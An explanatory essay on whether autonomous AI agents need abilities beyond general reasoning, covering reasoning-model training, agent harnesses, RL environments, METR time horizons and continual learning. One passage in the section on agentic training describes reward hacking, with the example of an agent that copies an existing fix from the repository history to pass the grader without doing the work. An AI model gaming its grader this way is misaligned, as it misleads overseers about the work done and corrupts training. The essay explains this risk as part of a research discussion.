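# Does autonomous AI need abilities beyond general reasoning?

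## What reasoning and autonomy mean in language models, and how each is trained

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of existing text, then train it further to make its output useful. Since 2024, much of that further training has aimed to improve reasoning, the ability to work through a hard problem in mathematics or programming and reach the right answer. Over the same period, models have also become more autonomous, able to pursue a goal for longer and more reliably without a human correcting them. Researchers disagree about whether this gain in autonomy resulted from better reasoning or from training aimed at autonomy itself.

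### Training a model to reason

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of thought before answering. It is trained to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives scores and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12%.

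OpenAI published few details of the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek published many. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a simple program can check. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem. For mathematics, a rule-based grader compares the final answer with the known one; for programming, it runs the code against test cases. (A second, smaller matter is that the model also earns reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) The training algorithm, GRPO, then converts each attempt's score *r* into an "advantage":

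A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all 16 are wrong, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

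DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model saw no worked examples of good reasoning during this training, but its answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its own steps, with a sudden jump in its use of the word "wait". OpenAI similarly described o1 as learning to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was not working. These skills are very close to those one would want in a system that works alone, which is a large part of why people think training for reasoning might also produce autonomy.

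### From a model to an agent

An *agent* is a language model that, in the software developer Simon Willison's definition, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses the next step.

The software around the model is the *harness*. In each turn, as Wolfe describes in *Agentic RL*, the model writes text that may include a request to use a tool, in a fixed format. If it does, the harness pauses the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and lets it continue. After each turn the harness checks whether to stop, for example because the tests pass, the model has marked the work complete, or the model has reached its turn limit. Many harnesses also summarise earlier text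 when it grows too long, and some keep a memory between sessions.

The harness affects an agent's performance enough to make its scores hard to interpret. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to repair software, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on the current folder) after the agent had moved to another folder. Without retraining the model, the engineers changed the tool to accept only full addresses, and the mistakes stopped. An agent's poor score can therefore come from weak reasoning, lack of practice at acting, or a badly designed tool, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

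### A worked example: fixing a bug

An agent might be asked to fix a bug in a small online shop's code repository, the folder that holds a program's files and the history of every change to them. Customers who enter a discount code pay the wrong amount, and one automated test fails. The agent has a command line and no human help. This task differs from a one-shot reasoning test, in which a model receives a question and a grader marks its single written answer.

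| Step | What the agent has to do | Does a one-shot reasoning test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the files | Search the repository for the code that computes prices | No; the question already contains what the model needs |
| Plan | Form a theory of the bug and choose a change | Yes |
| Edit | Write new code and put it in the right place | The writing, but not the placing |
| Run the tests | Issue the correct command | No |
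| Read the failure | Work out from an error message what is still wrong | The inference, if the question includes the message |
| Undo a bad edit | Notice that a change made things worse and restore the file | Only the analogous step within a chain of thought |
| Decide it is finished | Check that the bug is gone and nothing else broke, then stop | Barely; the test ends when the model answers |

Planning is the only step that a reasoning test clearly covers, though it covers parts of several others. The row on undoing a bad edit is the most contentious. In a chain of thought, a wrong turn only uses up tokens, because the model can write "wait" and resume from an earlier line that is still there. In the repository, the bad edit stays in the file until the agent reverses it, and ten turns later the agent may be hunting for a bug that it introduced itself. A model that is good at retracting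 a line of algebra may or may not be good at this, and the fact that both count as "correcting a mistake" doesn't settle the question.

### One-step and many-step problems

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference formally, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decision-making. In each state, a decision-maker takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and the action.

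Conventional reinforcement learning for language models reduces this process to a *one-step decision problem*. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode ends after that answer. Training maximises E[r(a)], the expected score of an answer *a*.

An agent faces a *many-step problem with hidden state*, which mathematicians call a partially observable Markov decision process. At turn *t* the world is in state sₜ, but the agent receives only an observation oₜ = O(sₜ). Its action aₜ may be text, which leaves the world as it was, or a tool call, which can fetch information or change something. The next state follows the probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and training maximises the expected total reward over all the turns:

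E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the online shop, the state comprises every file, installed library and running process. The observation might be the forty lines of code that the agent has just opened. The agent can't see the rest, which might include a second file that also applies the discount and that the agent's edit is about to break.

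Whether reasoning is "one-step" depends on how one counts steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author survey, counts each token as an action, so one answer to a mathematics problem becomes a sequence of thousands of decisions. Wolfe does the same. Counted this way, reasoning also has many steps, but it still involves no outside world. The state is the text so far, the model has access to all of it, and adding a token changes it in exactly one way. Autonomous tasks differ in having a hidden and changeable environment, however the steps are counted.

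In a survey of what they call agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write an agent's behaviour as the probability of a thought given the history so far, multiplied by the probability of an action given that history and that thought. This doesn't show that thinking and acting are two abilities, since any joint probability can be split this way, and in their formula a single set of model weights produces both factors. But the formula can be used to state the disagreement precisely. People who think that reasoning suffices expect that once the thought is good, the right action follows with little further training.

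### How agentic training differs

*Agentic training* uses the same cycle of attempts, grades and updates, but replaces the written problem with an *RL environment*, a simulated workplace. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, define the environment as the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For the bug, the environment supplies an operating system and tools, the task supplies a saved version of the repository with a failing test, and the grader runs the tests afterwards. Interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000.

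Other environments are copies of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal or Excel. Many train *computer use*, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In some, though, the agent receives a structured description of the page instead of a picture.

Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, one attempt's edit to the pricing file would show up in another. Running these copies is a heavy engineering burden. One team that Wolfe quotes launched 512 isolated copies in parallel at every round and crashed the software that managed them.

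It is also harder to work out which of an agent's actions deserve credit or blame. By Zhang's figures, a reasoning attempt is a single piece of text of 500 to 30,000 or more tokens, while an agent's attempt takes 10 to 100 or more turns; in one set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so if an agent breaks the wrong file at turn 3, then takes sixty sensible actions and fails, those actions are penalized as much as the mistake. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail grade, the learning signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in the single-answer case. This estimate rests on a rough argument about variance, not a measurement, and Zhang grants that comparing attempts within a group reduces the problem. The developers of the language model GLM-5.2 responded to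 the problem by replacing GRPO with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second, learned estimator to judge individual tokens.

I think this supports the claim that autonomy is a separate ability less strongly than it seems to. Long tasks are hard to train on, but training on them may still teach what the model would have learned from other training.

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score from the grader without doing the task. An agent asked to fix the shop's bug might instead search the repository's history for a later version that already contains the fix. If the grader misses this, training would reinforce looking up the answer, and the rising score would look like a gain in autonomy.

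### Measuring autonomy

Developers can also use an environment only for scoring, as an *agentic benchmark*. This is a test scored on what the agent gets done rather than on one written answer. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are real ones from the code-hosting site GitHub and closely resemble the bug in the online shop.

The *time horizon* puts results from many such tasks on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This is different from how long the agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish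 the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report on METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to that report, the update estimates that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Such estimates can be very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee also points out that the test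 tasks are well defined and self-contained, while much real work is not.

The main problem with using time horizons to answer this question is that longer tasks tend to be harder in several ways at once. A job that takes an expert eight hours has more steps than a ten-minute job, and the steps are probably harder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. Either side of the argument could cite that explanation as support.

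### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about autonomy often run together three claims:

1. Better reasoning is enough to produce autonomy.
2. Autonomy needs training of its own.
3. That training can be funded or withheld separately from the training that makes models more capable in general.

People who want to favour tools that assist humans over systems that act alone can fund better reasoning without also advancing autonomy only if claim (3) is true. Otherwise, money spent on better assistants also brings autonomous systems closer, and these people would have to rely on other means, such as limits on what deployed agents may do.

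(3) does not follow from (2). For example, children have to be taught to read, because they don't learn it merely by becoming better speakers. But no school could teach them to read novels without also enabling them to read contracts.

The same could be true of the agent in the online shop. Suppose experiments showed that no model learns to undo a bad edit without practice in real repositories. Claim (2) would then hold, at least for that step. But a company selling a coding assistant that a programmer supervises throughout also wants a model that can read a failing test and reverse a bad change, and it would buy the same environments to get one. Barber and Denain add that laboratories turn successful attempts into examples for ordinary supervised training, which mixes practice at acting with everything else the model learns. Withholding the practice would then make the supervised assistant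 worse as well.

Claim (1) does not entirely rule out (3), either. If reasoning alone would eventually produce autonomy, but training in environments would produce it sooner, then a laboratory could pay for environments to speed autonomy up. Without them, autonomy would still emerge eventually if the laboratory kept improving its models' reasoning.

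## The view that autonomy follows from general reasoning

Defenders of this view think that reasoning is the hard part of acting, and that a model with good enough general reasoning needs little else. Two of the best-known are Shunyu Yao, whom OpenAI lists among the contributors to its reasoning model o3, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Their arguments are less similar than they first appear, and Amodei's does not really support the claim that reasoning alone is enough.

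### Thinking as a kind of action

Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) starts from the failure of OpenAI's early plan to build general agents by turning computers and websites into games and applying reinforcement learning to them. The approach worked for the video game Dota and for controlling a robotic hand, but it never came close for ordinary computer use, and an agent that had learned one domain was no better at the next. Yao had the same trouble in 2019, when he trained the early language model GPT-2 to play text adventures. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and none of what it learned helped with a new one.

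According to Yao, people can pick up a new game quickly because they think between moves. A new player reasons that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, that no weapon is in sight, and that the locked chest is therefore worth opening. Little of this reasoning depends on the particular game. So Yao treats reasoning as an extra kind of action, which the agent can choose at any moment. Reasoning changes nothing in the outside world, but it affects what the agent does next.

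In classical reinforcement learning, adding thoughts as actions should make things worse. Suppose that one of two boxes contains $1 million, so a random pick is worth $500,000 on average. If there were also endless empty boxes, a random pick would be worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they are endless and none earns a reward by itself. Yao answers that a language model doesn't pick at random, because training on human text has already made useful thoughts more likely than useless ones, and that this carries over from one game to another. He apologises for not being able to explain it fully, so it is best taken as an intuition with some practical success behind it.

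Yao contributed to that success himself. In 2022, as a PhD student at Princeton, he proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, agents that reasoned succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for agents that only acted, according to TinyFish. This is good evidence that reasoning improves acting but much weaker evidence that acting needs nothing else, and the agents that reasoned still failed at more than a quarter of the tasks.

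Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* draws the connection more directly, describing reasoning as what allows an agent to break a goal into steps, recover from mistakes and adapt when a page changes. The agent with the faulty discount code, for example, has to form a theory of the bug, check it against the failing test and abandon it if the test still fails. A reasoning model does much the same with a line of algebra. The agent also has to undo a bad edit, but an advocate can reply that the difficult part is noticing that the edit was bad, since restoring the file takes one command. This seems right for a single edit but is less clear for a job with hundreds of steps.

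Yao also claims that a single recipe (language pretraining, scale, and reasoning mixed with action) now works for software engineering, creative writing, competition mathematics and operating a mouse and keyboard. He writes that a researcher's special method might raise the score on one task by 5%, while OpenAI's next reasoning model raises it by 30% without being aimed at that task. Yao uses these percentages as illustrations and cites no measurement for them. Whether the model's gain would be untargeted is also open to question, because OpenAI had by then started to train its reasoning models to use tools.

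### Amodei's analogy with GPT-2

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use Slack or a web browser if the same models will soon learn such things on the fly. Patel was drawing on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need a custom environment for each program.

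Amodei replied with an analogy from the history of pretraining, which goes as follows:

1. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fiction and roughly a billion words long. Getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds.
2. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and it began to generalize. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen.
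3. Reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Laboratories began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are adding many other kinds of task.
4. Generalization should therefore follow here too, once the range of tasks is wide enough.

Amodei says Anthropic builds training environments to get varied data from which the model will generalize, rather than to cover each skill. On this account, a copy of Slack used as an environment is like one web page among millions.

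Amodei doesn't say how to test this, but the analogy leads to fairly definite predictions. Practice in many environments should make a model better at using programs that no environment copies. For the same total amount of practice, a hundred different environments should help more with an unfamiliar program than a single environment would. Laboratories should also eventually find that an environment for a new program adds very little, because the model can already use the program, and the analogy fails if they still have to buy one for every program.

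The argument has some weak points. GPT-2 had more varied data than GPT-1, but it was also a larger model trained on more text. Amodei's own list of what matters in training includes raw compute and the quantity of data as well as a broad distribution, so some of the improvement he credits to breadth may have come from scale. Breadth was also nearly free for GPT-2 because people had already written the web, whereas somebody has to build each training environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, so a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. A large laboratory could pay that, but a million tasks is still far fewer than the number of pages on the web.

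The prediction is most doubtful for work that no program can grade. Amodei says that models already generalize substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, and he is almost certain that this will continue. He has a little doubt about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested work of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nine months after the interview, the generalization that Amodei expects was still quite incomplete. That is consistent with his guess that systems matching human experts across the board were one to three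 years away.

Amodei thinks that better reasoning alone is not enough to produce autonomy, and that models also need a great deal of practice in environments. But he disputes that this practice builds a separate ability. If he is right, practice at acting is simply more varied training data, and it produces a model that is better at most things. Autonomy would then need training in environments, in line with claim (2). But a laboratory that gave up the environments would lose general ability along with autonomy, which would count against claim (3).

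Yao's position is closer to the strict claim, but he makes an exception for familiarity. He notes that a human engineer gets better at fixing issues in a codebase as she comes to know it, while an agent can solve many issues in the same codebase without becoming more familiar with it. Amodei worries about this less. A coding agent can read the codebase into its context (the text the model is working from), and he thinks this quickly gives it the familiarity that a new employee takes months to build. Patel objected that code is unusual because nearly everything one needs to know about it is written down.

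### The record of rising scores

These arguments matter largely because better reasoners have also become better agents. OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April 2025, seven months after the early version of o1. It reported that o3 set a new record on SWE-bench, the test built from real software problems, without a harness designed specially for the model. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and programming was among the areas where it did best.

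METR's time horizons cover a longer period. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates under the name Time Horizon 1.1:

| Model | 50% time horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

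The individual figures are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This could reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 256. The January revision had raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, and most changes like this came from a different selection of tasks and from chance. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

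The upward trend is much more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty about human working times throughout the calculation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the rise from GPT-4 less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which is entirely above 30 minutes.

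It is less clear how far the trend carries over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeeded about half the time was therefore two to four hours, well short of the working week that METR's November update reportedly estimates for recent models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do at present. He may be right that the chart overstates current abilities, but OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months, which is consistent with the upward trend in METR's.

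Success rates also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for serving models to users. The low score for serving code is easy to explain, since that code is probably hard to reason about. The gap between monitoring and launching is harder to explain if reasoning is what matters. Launching a run doesn't obviously take more reasoning than monitoring one, though it does give an agent more chances to break something. OpenAI doesn't rank these tasks by how hard the reasoning is, so the gap is only weak evidence that other abilities matter.

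### Tool training arrived with the reasoning

A more basic problem with using the record as evidence for this view is that the models practised with tools while they were learning to reason. According to OpenAI's announcement of o3, the company used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, let the model think for longer before answering, and used reinforcement learning to teach it how and when to use tools. OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed. One would expect o3 to improve on o1 whether autonomy comes from reasoning or from practice with tools.

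Even scores on a mathematics exam can now reflect tool use as well as reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code, and the company warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools.

Later models have the same problem. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was merging the reasoning of its o-series with the tool use of its GPT series. In Amodei's history, reinforcement learning was applied first to mathematics, then to code and then to many other tasks, over roughly the period in which the horizons grew. METR puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The arrival of reasoning models could explain this acceleration, but training in environments was expanding too, so someone who thought that autonomy needs its own training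 would also have predicted it. Correlations between reasoning scores and agentic scores are also hard to interpret, because the laboratories were working on both at once.

### Whether the extra training taught anything new

Advocates can accept this and reply that practice with tools played a minor role. A person who has always driven on the right needs a little practice to drive on the left, but she already knows how to drive. Similarly, training with tools might bring out an ability that a model already has.

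Amazon researchers took questions from standard tests, including the mathematics collections MATH and GSM8K, and put them inside web pages. The model had to read the question on the page, click on a box and type the answer. It did well on these problems as plain text but much worse in the web page, where it often wrote only that there was an input field and that it would now type something in, without working out the answer. In some versions the researchers also put the question into the prompt, to check whether the model was misreading the page.

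They then applied reinforcement learning inside the page, rewarding only correct submissions. After about one pass over a few thousand questions, most of the gap was gone. The model also improved at web-page versions of questions on history, law and medicine, though it had practised only on mathematics. The researchers think that earlier training to act efficiently as an agent had suppressed the model's reasoning, and that the new training reactivated it.

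This is evidence against the simplest version of the view, because the model's reasoning did not carry over to the web page by itself. But it fits the reply fairly well, because the practice was brief and its effects spread to other subjects. Amazon used a few thousand questions, while DeepSeek's reasoning run went through about 330,000 problems, counting repeats. By comparison, Amazon's training seems to have adjusted abilities the model already had more than it taught new ones.

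However, Amazon describes these results without publishing the scores, and the tasks were about as simple as agent tasks get. The agent had almost nothing to break and very little to keep track of.

Amazon also reports that agents did better at real web tasks if they were first trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An agent trained directly on web tasks scrolled aimlessly when asked to count the reviews containing a certain word, while one with the extra training searched methodically. It looks like better reasoning made the agent more autonomous, but Amazon gives only a few examples and doesn't say whether the two agents received the same total amount of training.

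A better experiment would train two copies of one model with equal computing power. One copy would train only on questions with a single written answer, and the other would spend part of its computing power training in environments. Both would then attempt long tasks in the same harness, using programs that neither had practised with. If autonomy follows from general reasoning, the first copy should do nearly as well as the second, and a short period of practice should close any remaining gap. It would help to repeat the experiment with stronger reasoners, which should need less practice if practice only brings out existing ability.

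One could also let the first copy try each task many times before any practice, to see what it can already do. If it succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If its success rate then rose to 60%, practice would have made it more reliable at something it could already do. If the copy had failed in thousands of attempts and succeeded regularly after practice, it would be much more plausible that it had learned something new.

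The practice would matter even with the first result, because autonomy depends partly on reliability. People would not leave an agent unsupervised on a task it completes 2% of the time.

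## The view that autonomy needs training or abilities of its own

People who doubt that reasoning is enough disagree about what is missing. Some see autonomy as a bundle of skills, such as using a browser or undoing a bad edit, which developers have to train but can add one training environment at a time. Others think that these environments can only partly prepare an agent, and that it must also learn after release, because most jobs depend on things that a worker can only learn by doing that job.

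### Training the skills one by one

The blog post *Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents* criticizes researchers for testing most new training methods on mathematics and rarely on agents. Its author tried one method that rewards good intermediate steps on agents that search for information, and suspects that it can improve the steps without improving the final answers. The author admits to having run too few experiments to be sure, so the post gives more reason to think the question is open than to think that reasoning and agents need very different training.

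OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that gathers and combines information from across the web, is a more concrete case. OpenAI said it trained the agent on tasks requiring a browser and Python, with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, infers that this training made the model more reliable at the separate tasks within a long piece of research, and that OpenAI got it to carry out the whole piece by prompting it and letting it run for longer. If he is right, the separate tasks needed their own training, which fits the bundle view. But the model could then combine them without being graded on the whole, which suggests that it drew on a more general ability. Neither conclusion is secure, because Lambert is working from a few sentences in a product announcement.

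The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks developers could train agents to do many long jobs in this way. Dwarkesh Patel doubted that agents would soon do a small business's taxes, partly because an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies that developers can break the job into small tasks, then train and grade the agent on each one separately. The agent would still have to put the tasks in the right order and notice when one had gone wrong, but someone who thinks autonomy follows from reasoning would count both as reasoning.

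### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used the trade in environments to argue against people who expect human-like AI workers soon. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Laboratories pay for environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.
2. Human workers don't rehearse every program they might ever need. They learn on the job.
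3. If models will soon learn on the job too, the practice is pointless.
4. If they won't, human-like AI workers are not close.

Patel thinks the laboratories' purchases show that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly. But (3) is too strong, because practice can be worth paying for even if it will soon be unnecessary. Suppose a laboratory buys 500 spreadsheet tasks at $2,000 each, for $1 million, and the resulting model brings in an extra $1 million a month. The purchase pays for itself in a month, so it would make sense even if the laboratory were certain that a model released a year later could learn spreadsheets by itself.

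So laboratories' spending on environments shows that practice is still useful despite transfer. Transfer may already be strong, and the spending is little evidence of how good it will be in two years. Amodei's answer, that environments supply the variety from which general skill develops, gives laboratories another reason to buy them.

Patel himself considers a related objection, that training a skill once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. This is a large concession, because the browser was one of his two examples of pointless practice. His remaining claim is that most jobs also require skills specific to one company, which no laboratory could train in advance. That may well be true, but it doesn't depend on what laboratories spend.

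Patel also discusses people who expect laboratories to use this clumsy training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn from experience. He replies that a laboratory with this plan would not need to train models to make PowerPoint slides. However, a laboratory needs revenue while it pursues the plan, and customers will pay for slides. He also finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. This is less obvious than he suggests, since people have built chess programs that play far better than they do.

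Robotics gives him better evidence because it lets him compare human and AI learners on the same hardware. After very little training, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. The hardware is therefore good enough, but the robots lack a controller that learns as quickly as a person does. Without one, developers have to collect examples of laundry and dishes from a thousand different homes.

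But the person at the controls has had decades of practice with objects and has a brain shaped by evolution. Amodei told Patel something similar about language models, which start from random weights. He places their initial training somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, the fair comparison is with how quickly a fully trained model learns something new, and the thousand homes count as part of its initial training.

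### Why some work resists training in advance

Patel describes a biologist who spent part of her work looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher who was at dinner with her said this was a textbook problem and that a laboratory could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that it could, but thinks the researcher missed the point, because another biology laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have some other small task next week. Her employer values her because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

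This example raises a problem for the bundle view. If autonomy is a bundle of skills that differs between workplaces and changes from week to week, no developer can train all of it before release. An agent would need *on-the-job learning*, also called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained after deployment.

Current models mostly lack the ability to learn after release. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so a user's correction doesn't change them. If a programmer tells the online shop's agent on Monday that discounts always round down, the agent will know this on Tuesday only if the harness has saved a note and puts it back into the model's input.

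In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that more training environments won't solve the problem. A program must be able to check the result of a task, and the developer must also be able to run the task thousands of times from the same starting point. Patel gives this second requirement as one reason for slow progress in computer use. Software repositories meet it easily, because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy. But an election campaign takes months and depends on what real people do, and nobody can run it again with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. Patel says much the same of winning court cases and building a company.

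GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group. A campaign happens once, so the group would contain one attempt, and its average would be that attempt's own score. The difference would be r − r = 0 whether the candidate won or lost, so the model would learn nothing. PPO's learned estimator avoids this problem, but it would need a great deal of experience with campaigns before its estimates were very useful.

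An agent needs *sample efficiency* for such work, which is the ability to learn a lot from each piece of experience. Patel estimates that models have about a millionth of human sample efficiency during training, but his essay doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. He grants that the gap may matter less than it seems, because training happens once and benefits billions of sessions, and models already learn quickly within a session. He also calls it an open question whether practice in enough environments would produce an agent that could advise a Senate candidate well without ever having run a campaign.

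One piece of evidence Patel offers against it is fairly weak. Amodei had told him that a model may perform worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the length of the text the model is given, and a model can fail to use a very long text for reasons unrelated to planning a long task.

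Richard Sutton makes a broader claim, which he calls the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep revising what it knows. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that do this. His premise is hard to dispute, but a simulator can leave out most of the world and still teach something useful, as flight simulators do for pilots. The disagreement is about how much a particular job depends on what the simulator leaves out.

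### The cost of keeping everything in context

An agent could instead keep all its experience in its context, for example six months of work if that is how long a new employee needs to become useful. Patel raises this possibility on the optimists' behalf but argues that it scales badly.

For every token in its context, a model stores a set of numbers (the KV cache) that lets it refer back to that token. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, this takes 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the model's weights. Patel estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens. An agent that watched a screen for six months of 40-hour weeks, about 1,040 hours, would accumulate roughly a billion tokens and 320 terabytes of cache. Written work would need much less, and Patel mentions methods for compressing the cache, so this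 total is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

During training, by contrast, the same model has about 0.075 bits of weights for each token it reads, about 35 million times less than in context. Patel thinks this compression has benefits beyond saving memory. A person who becomes good at a job keeps a few lessons and a sense of how things fit together, rather than a word-for-word memory of every day.

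Keeping experience in context also means that other copies of the model don't benefit from it. By Patel's estimate, laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, which does almost nothing to improve them. One exception is the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing from every request, which is whether people accept the suggested edits. Patel knows of no released model that learns different things for different users. One user doesn't produce enough data for that.

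### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Patel's preferred remedy is *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model that has just finished a long session trains a copy of itself that hasn't seen it. It works like this:

1. An agent works through a long session, and its context fills with what it has tried and learned. The model with this context becomes the teacher.
2. The same model without the context becomes the student. It attempts a real task and writes its own answer.
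3. At each token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities the student gave to the possible next tokens with those the teacher gives after reading the same text.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The developer can then discard the session's context, because the next session starts from the updated weights.

If *c* is the session's context, *x* the task and *y* the student's answer, training minimises

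E[ Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₍before t₎), p(· | c, x, y₍before t₎) ) ]

where the average is over answers written by the student and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The only difference between the two terms is *c*, so what the student learns is whatever the session added.

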